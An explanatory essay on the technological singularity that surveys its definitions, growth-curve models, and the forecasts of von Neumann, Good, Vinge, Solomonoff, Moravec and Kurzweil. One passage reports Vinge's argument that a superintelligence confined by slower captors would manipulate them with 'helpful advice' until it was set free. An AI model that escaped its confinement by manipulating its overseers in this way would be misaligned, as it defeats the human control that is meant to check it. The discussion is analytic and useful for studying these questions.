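# The technological singularity: its meanings, its forecasts, and what is expected after it

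## What the singularity means, and the growth curves behind the word

The technological singularity is the expected point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. People design machines, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and the pace of invention would no longer depend on human brains. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. The statistician I. J. Good described the runaway mechanism in 1965, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, followed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, made the word popular. People disagree about whether such a transition will come and whether it has already begun, and some of that disagreement arises only because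 they use the word for several different events.

### Four senses of the word

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University, counted nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and saw three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had already described the same three groups as separate schools on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), giving each a modest core claim and a strong one.

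Believers in accelerating change hold that technological progress speeds up further progress. Things change faster now than they did 500 years ago, and they changed faster then than 5,000 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. The strong version of this view adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The singularity in this sense is a point on a growth curve that people can already plot. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this version.

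Vinge meant nearly the opposite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He expected this break to come from minds greater than human ones, so fast progress without them would not qualify. He allowed four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, people so closely joined to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Yudkowsky named this school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. This example does not support the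 stronger claim that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", because a spectator who cannot predict any of the moves can still predict with some confidence who will win.

Good's runaway is the basis of the intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky himself belonged. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For the school's strong claim, Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, capability surges until it meets physical limits. If the average is below one, the process dies away. The philosopher David Chalmers took the explosion as the core meaning of the word in *The Singularity* (2010). He placed it between a loose sense, in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable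 consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Kurzweil's own definition only partly fits the school to which Yudkowsky assigned him. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it to complete a merger of human thought with technology, after which nobody could tell person from machine. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) instead describes a more concrete event, in which nanotechnology connects the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiplies its computing power by millions. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would end the human era, whereas Kurzweil expects people to become those minds. *The Prophet*, a review of the later book in The New Republic, called his singularity "somewhat hard to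 pin down by design".

The core claims of the three schools support one another, but the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky showed with an example. In it, a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. If the strong claim of the event horizon is right, nobody can make that forecast, because it requires predicting what minds better than one's own will do. If the strong claim of the intelligence explosion is right, the forecast is too low, because engineers who think at the speed of transistors would shorten the doubling time that human engineers set. Kurzweil makes this kind of forecast in *The Six Epochs*. He predicts that by the end of the century, more than fifty years after his date for the singularity, 2045, the nonbiological part of human intelligence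 will have trillions of trillions of times the power of the unaided brain.

Kurzweil has an answer to half of this. In 2024 he wrote that the word is a metaphor for how little people can grasp of the change at their present level of intelligence, and that they will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. A limit on understanding that moves as people become more intelligent is a much weaker claim than Vinge's wall. Quantities such as computations per dollar are also easier to forecast than what people will do with the computations, which helps his case. But the objection about speed remains, because a curve fitted to the work of human engineers is weak evidence about how fast nonhuman engineers would work.

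The black-hole image has since gained another meaning. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and that June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we had already passed it. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who quotes both men in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), takes the phrase to mean a point of no return, after which no one can stop the process. This differs from Yudkowsky's event horizon, which is about whether anyone can foresee the process, because an irreversible process can still be predictable.

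### When, how fast, and what then

Forecasting the singularity involves three questions that people often confuse: when machines will reach the human level, how fast they will go past it, and what will follow. A timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question from its date. A forecaster may have no view on what superintelligent machines or enhanced people would then do.

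Chalmers claimed that there will be AI of at least human level, that it will lead to AI beyond the human level, and that this will lead to superintelligence. He expected the first step "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step "soon after", meaning within decades. Each claim holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes. His personal guesses treated the arrival date of human-level AI separately from the speed of progress after it. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half. Yet he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the final step to superintelligence. It is just as coherent to expect human-level machines soon and slow progress beyond them.

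The date also depends on how the forecaster defines human-level machine intelligence. The term means AI that does nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people, but it does not specify which people. Chalmers chose the average human. Kurzweil's standard is far higher. According to the legal site JD Supra, he requires an AI to match the top experts in every field at once, which no single person has ever done. A system could meet Chalmers's standard years before it met Kurzweil's, so two forecasters who expect the same advances in AI could still predict different dates.

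Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Chalmers suggested that "far" could mean as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different minds, and he granted that a critic might reject that assumption. Speed alone is a poor substitute for superintelligence. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of canine experience, would arrive at any human insight.

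In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which helps build the next. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as the mechanism that drives the intelligence explosion, which is the process that leads to the singularity, a hypothetical end state.

Some definitions of the mechanism are much broader than others. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term for any such loop, including one in which humans still do almost all the work and one whose gains soon fade. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter scheme, which distinguishes a weak form, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from a strong form, in which it improves its own ability to improve. They find no deployed system that has convincingly shown the strong form.

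Existing systems fall at different points on this scale. Klainerman notes that AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go within a learning framework that its human designers had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and some of its changes make it better at making later changes. He considers neither system close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. So recursive self-improvement has begun by Ord's definition, but this evidence doesn't show that it has begun by the strict one.

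### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A feedback loop can be written as an equation. Let A stand for the capability of AI, or for the level of technology in general, and suppose that the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A climbs in a straight line. With p = 1, growth is proportional to A, which gives the exponential A = A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting value and every doubling takes the same time. Values of p between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

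Above 1 the behaviour changes in kind, because doubling A now more than doubles the speed at which it grows. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives

A(t) = [A0^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. Since A is the bracket raised to a negative power, A becomes infinite at the moment the bracket reaches zero, which is

t* = 1/((p−1)·k·A0^(p−1))

This growth is hyperbolic, and t* is its finite-time singularity. If A0 = 1, k = 0.1 per year and p = 2, the formula gives t* = 10 years.

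| Years elapsed | p = 0 (straight line) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbola) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

After five years the hyperbola is only modestly ahead of the exponential. After nine years the exponential has reached about 2.5 and the hyperbola 10, and the hyperbola grows tenfold again in under eleven months. It pulls ahead because its doubling time keeps halving, while the exponential always takes 6.9 years to double. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, and this endless series of intervals adds up to exactly 10 years.

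In 1996 Yudkowsky published an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the newest chips. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed follows the same p = 2 curve, with k = 0.25.

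A hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date, t*, which a modeller who trusts the fit can calculate from past data alone. An exponential has no special point, so anyone who wants a date from it must bring in a threshold from outside, such as the computing power of a human brain. The "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, changes position on a plot with the scale of the vertical axis.

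The singularity date, t*, depends heavily on p. With k held at 0.1, lowering p from 2 to 1.1 moves t* from year 10 to year 100. After nine years, the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 2.57 and the exponential 2.46, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. A decade of data might therefore fail to show whether a singularity lies ahead.

Not every singularity requires hyperbolic growth. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and Sandberg describes a takeover with no acceleration. In Sandberg's sketch, machine intelligence rises linearly from far below the human level. People barely notice differences among minds much weaker than their own, so the machines seem to make no progress for years and then seem to pass rapidly through the narrow human range.

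Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of the singularity but remarks that few people, if any, think it plausible. Physical limits are very wide but finite. A one-kilogram system a metre in size can hold something like 10^43 bits, and a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. Modellers therefore treat t* as physicists treat a singularity in their own equations, as a sign that some effect the model leaves out must take over. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, wrote that such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the model must fail by t*, but its equation doesn't show what happens instead. Growth might level off into an S-shaped curve, and one of Sandberg's nine meanings puts the singularity at the midpoint of such a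 curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow.

Some growth economists have gone further and rejected the equation. A 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses required that, in any plausible account, knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never started from zero at a finite date in the past. Values of p above 1 violate the first condition and values below 1 violate the second, so only exponential growth, where p equals 1, satisfies both. Sandberg replied that a simplified model doesn't need to hold for all time. Ord adds that if A levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola may fit for only a short period and still be accurate across an enormous range of capability. Sandberg and Ord have the stronger argument, because a rule against models that eventually break down would also exclude the exponential, which outgrows every physical limit too, though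 later than a hyperbola does.

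## 1958 to 1998: the first arguments and the first dates

### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of the word "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in one sentence of an obituary. John von Neumann died in February 1957, and Ulam (1958) wrote an account of his life, *John von Neumann*, for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and human life were changing ever faster. He wrote that the change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them.

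Ulam did not date the conversation, and his wording doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the term. His sentence gives no mechanism or forecast, and it doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last working years on a theory of automata. In a letter announcing the first draft, Ulam (1957) had told Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote it in haste to meet a deadline.

In mathematics, though, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. The hyperbola 1/(10 − t) has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, because its size grows without limit as t approaches 10. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and comes as close as you like to every value. Read literally, the term describes a future that nobody can extrapolate, which is closer to Vinge's later meaning than to any growth curve. But von Neumann may have used "essential"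 to mean only "fundamental".

### The doomsday equation

Two years later, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois put a date on a singularity of the orderly kind. Their subject was the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest equation for a population of size N:

dN/dt = αN

Here α is the yearly birth rate minus the death rate. If α is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let α fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. That gives an S-shaped curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

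Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. Animals that cannot coordinate play something close to a zero-sum game against one another. People form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at removing hazards and raising living standards, so α could rise with N. They tried a weak dependence,

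α = α0·N^(1/k)

where α0 and k are constants. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = α0·N^(1+1/k), which is the hyperbolic growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where K is another constant and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called t0 "doomsday".

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to almost 1960, and fitted the curve by least squares. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, and the estimates scattered around it by about 7 per cent. A k of 0.990 means a p of about 2.01. Because k is close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday gives roughly the population, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

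The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 is a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The estimate has a margin of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was plainly a joke. The paper's other jokes include recommending space travel as a cure for overcrowding, with the regret that the travellers can have no re-entry permit. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless described von Foerster as the latest to warn of extinction, with "earnest and scholarly equations".

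Despite the jokes, von Foerster and colleagues were making a serious claim about method. According to them, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because few countries held censuses before the eighteenth century, so the early figures are largely reconstructions, and nearly all of a hyperbola's growth comes in that last 4 per cent.

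The formula also fails when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues expected it to fail for the distant past, when a few scattered people could hardly have formed a coalition, but they did not allow for a similar failure in the future. They reasoned that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for three more, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

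Here is how the formula's values compare with the actual population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The growth rate showed that the forecast was failing long before the population totals did. The forecast hyperbola required the rate to rise every year, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Population stayed slightly above the curve until the mid-1990s only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted during the peak.

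So the equation failed within about a decade of publication, half a century before its date. Popular accounts such as Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* revived it as the date came near, but by then the error was enormous. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest date within the stated margin, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 29 billion people for the start of 2026.

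It failed because people began to have fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to bring the average family down to just above two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Most of the fall happened without one. Their coalition argument may still be right about living standards, but the assumption that better living conditions go on producing more people did not hold.

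Scott Alexander connected the episode to machine intelligence in his essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019). In his account, more people produce more technology, which supports more people, and the loop broke when population growth slowed. He suggested that AI might restore this loop by turning money into researchers without anyone having to raise children. He labelled the essay "very speculative" (SSC Podcast, 2019). This is a new use of the equation, since the 1960 paper treats technology only as background and does not discuss thinking machines. Economists have since tested the same kind of curve on world output.

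### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good supplied a mechanism that needs no population growth. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, developed ideas from talks he had given in 1962 and 1963. The argument takes only a few lines:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
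2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step is stronger than it looks. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they were, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. But the phrase "any person" leaves a gap, because large teams design advanced machines, and a machine that outdoes every individual might not outdo a team working together.

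The fourth step needs a further premise that Good did not state. Machines could keep designing better machines without causing an explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find. Good's definition implies that the machines can do the designing, but it doesn't specify how hard each new design would be. Later philosophers have restated the argument with this premise made explicit, and most of the dispute is now about whether it is true.

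Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit this condition, as well as the paper's first sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so much of the paper deals with how the brain might store meanings and memories. He built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of nerve cells that fire together form the units of thought, and proposed that smaller, overlapping groups also contribute to thought.

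No one had built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. Good had forecast one only as "more probable than not", so a single miss is weak evidence against his judgement. The miss does not count against the explosion argument, which is about what would follow if someone built such a machine, whenever that happened.

### Vinge's limit and his window

Vernor Vinge argued from the same mechanism that prediction has a limit. doc.surf's *Technological singularity* records that he first made the point in a 1983 article, where he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The equations of physics stop giving sensible answers there.

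Ten years later, Vinge distinguished his singularity from von Neumann's, which he took to mean ordinary progress. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

He used an analogy from evolution to argue for a sudden break. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results. People can imagine the outcome of an action without taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations at far higher speed would outpace people as people outpaced animals, and that developments that once seemed a million years off might arrive within a century.

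A participant in an online debate, part of which survives as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, noted that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the human brain had not become any faster. Acceleration evidently has other causes, so speed of thought may matter less than Vinge assumed. The objection doesn't show that faster minds would have no effect on progress, because history contains no case in which thought itself sped up.

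Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he based this forecast on progress in computer hardware. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, all but biological improvement of the brain, depend largely on better computers, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising things that were thirty years away, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

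Vinge argued that linking people to computers might well be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems on the human side. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

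Vinge also did not expect anyone to be able to stop the work. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that another got there first. He thought that confining the resulting intelligence would fail too. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

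Unlike most early forecasters, Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. If machine minds were impossible, or if brains computed far more than most people believed, nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. There would be no runaway, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. Ordinary processors' clock speeds did stall around 2005, but chip makers then put more processors on each chip and computing power per dollar kept rising, so the levelling-off he described did not happen.

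Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without the kind of superhuman intelligence he meant. His wider window runs to the end of 2030. By his own reasoning, the early end of that window was less likely than the late end, because he thought the software would probably require many false starts and arrive only after hardware was well past the power of the brain.

### From an explosion to an infinity point

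Vinge gave a date for the start of the runaway but no equation for its speed. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory, had already written one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). The paper considers what happens once a machine can solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Such a machine would be cheap to copy because its memory transfers quickly between machines, so the research community could be enlarged just by spending money.

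Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the research community grows by the amount of money spent times the number of researchers each dollar buys. In the second, he assumes that the cost of computing falls at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. In his day that cost halved about every four years, so he set A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733. A community twice as large would halve it in two years.

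Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x in terms of c. Putting the result back into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with p = 2. Von Foerster and colleagues had found the same exponent to within about 1 per cent. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

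Spending has surprisingly little effect on when the infinity point comes. With R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community, and the infinity point comes after roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth, after about 21 and a half. Even a small buyer reaches it fairly soon, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

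To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985. Matching the human community would take ten thousand such machines, which would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of halving would cut that to about 100 million dollars by 2025. If someone then spent 10 million dollars a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinity point would fall in about 2036. He took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that date, and he expected growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine a century of advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, arriving in a single year.

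Solomonoff's date of 2036 is based on hardware prices and does not account for uncertainty about ideas. It holds only if a human-level machine exists by the time the hardware is cheap enough. Solomonoff regarded a general theory of problem solving as the critical bottleneck, and he thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He complained that commercial success had drawn bright graduate students away from such theory into expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules in a single field.

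Eliezer Yudkowsky reached an infinity by a simpler argument in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each smarter mind would take longer over the next step. Yudkowsky answered that smartness was unnecessary, because "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty.

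Yudkowsky was relying on the halving series of the speed explosion. Each doubling of speed takes two years as the artificial researchers experience them, so each takes half as much calendar time as the one before. Speed would therefore become infinite four calendar years after the researchers reach the human level. He didn't say when they would reach it, so his argument doesn't give a date.

Hanson (1996) briefly objected the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step from calendar years to subjective years needs an argument. The second objection is the serious one, because Yudkowsky's series relies on his assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of thought, which Hanson had questioned.

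Yudkowsky's total of 4 years depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each doubling takes g times as much thought as the one before. Each then takes g/2 times as much calendar time as the one before, and the total is 4/(2 − g) years, provided g is below 2. With g = 1 the total is Yudkowsky's 4 years, and with g = 1.5 it is 8 years. With g = 2 every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity, and with g above 2 each doubling takes longer than the last. So his claim that the speed-up would outrun any task, however its difficulty grows, is false if the task is designing faster computers.

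William Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, gave a reason to expect growth closer to the exponential case. Computers were already speeding up their own designers' work through simulators, circuit-layout programs and compilers, and the number of designers had risen considerably. The two-year doubling was therefore the product of a growing and better equipped workforce, not of a fixed amount of thought. Kitchen expected that adding intelligent machines to this process would produce a similar curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

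His observation weakens Solomonoff's model more than it weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the number of researchers, the doubling time should have shortened over decades of hiring, but by Kitchen's account it did not. Neither model accounts for the time needed to build chip factories or run physical experiments, which does not shrink just because researchers think faster. On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

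### Moravec's measure of the brain

Vinge and Solomonoff both needed a figure for the computing power of a human brain, but experts disagreed widely. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, computers would match the brain by about 2012 on the first estimate and about 2058 on the second. Most participants accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that parity was ten to forty years away.

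Moravec set out his reasoning most fully in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function well enough to compare it with a program. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and the retina as a whole delivers about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

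1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplying the retina's figure by that factor gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

The method's advantage over counting neurons is that it estimates how much computing an engineer needs to do the same job, without requiring the computer to reproduce every chemical detail of a cell. Its weakness is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina does. The retina is specialised tissue, and nobody could write a program equivalent to the parts of the brain that plan or use language, so there was no second measurement to check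 the assumption against. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, though, the forecast date moves back by only ten doublings, or about twenty years.

The forecast did well if judged on hardware alone. An expensive consumer graphics card of the mid-2020s performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second and costs a few thousand dollars. The comparison is rough because the card reaches that speed only on work it can split into many identical parts. The card's price also fits Solomonoff's guess, which implied about 10,000 dollars for one brain's worth of computing in 2025.

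Moravec did not estimate what the software would require. He treated hardware as the bottleneck because AI researchers had worked for decades with machines that ran about a million instructions per second, less than an insect's nervous system by his estimate, and their programs began to improve once faster machines became affordable in the 1990s. He inferred that software would follow hardware without much delay. But a computer as fast as the brain would still have to acquire what a brain knows, either from programmers or by learning, and the retina calculation covers only the computation needed to run a finished system. It does not estimate how much computation the learning would take, or how long people would need to discover a method that works.

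## From 1999: Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil used Moravec's comparison of computers with brains but assumed that computing power would grow faster. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that a 1,000-dollar computer would match the human brain around 2020 and that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His 2005 book added 2045 as the date of the singularity. Enough time has passed to check much of the short calculation behind the two dates.

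### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools is used to build the next. Engineers design new computers on the best existing ones, so each gain in computing speeds up work on the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that any single way of building computers follows an S-shaped curve as it runs into limits, but argued that a new method then takes over and growth continues. By his count this had already happened four times, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

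His evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second each delivered per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. The figure grew faster than exponentially, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

To explain this he used a model with two quantities, the power of computers per dollar (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build them (W):

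V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Together the equations give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added N, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = b·N·V

Knowledge now grows at a rate of abN, which itself rises exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. Such a curve eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it never becomes infinite. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil noted that dW/dt = W² would lead to a true infinity, but he rejected that equation because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. His own model has no finite-time singularity, so he had to choose a threshold to set his date.

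The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data was

calculations per second for 1,000 dollars = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for 1,000 dollars | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
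| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The forecast depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink for another half-century, not just staying at its 2001 level. Four successful changes of technology are also a small sample for concluding that a fifth will arrive on time. Kurzweil thought the law had deeper support because he saw the same acceleration in biological evolution. The physicist Theodore Modis has criticised the chart of cosmic milestones that Kurzweil drew to show this.

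### From 1,000 dollars to two dates

The calculation requires an estimate of how many calculations the brain performs each second. In 2001 Kurzweil put this at 2 × 10^16, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. For the 2005 book he preferred Moravec's approach, which had given about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of how the hearing system locates sounds also gave about 10^14, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, gave 10^15. Kurzweil chose 10^16 to be conservative.

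Like Moravec's estimate, the other two have the weakness of scaling up from tissue that processes senses or movement. All three could therefore be wrong for the same reason, so they support one another less than they seem to.

The next step is to estimate the year when 1,000 dollars will buy 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil's chart in the book put this at 2025. He moved it to around 2020 because specialised chips could be a thousand times more cost-effective on repetitive work, and because users could borrow the idle capacity of other people's computers over the Internet. He then added about a decade for the software, which he expected to come from reverse engineering the brain, to reach 2029. He based the decade on his judgement of how quickly neuroscience and brain scanning would advance, not on an equation in the model. The book's appendix puts brain-level computing for 1,000 dollars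 at 2023, and adding a decade to that would give 2033.

For 2045 Kurzweil added up all the computing that people would buy in a year. He assumed spending of 10^12 dollars, and he expected 1,000 dollars to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s:

(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second

Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26, so the machines built in one year would have a billion times the computing capacity of the human race. By the same method, new machines would equal the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil did not call that the singularity, because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. If he had chosen a threshold of a million instead of a billion, the date on his curve would have been about seven years earlier.

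The arithmetic is also less precise than the exact year suggests. The appendix gives 2049, not the mid-2040s, as the year when $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. The fitted curve gives only about one-fortieth of that figure for 2045.

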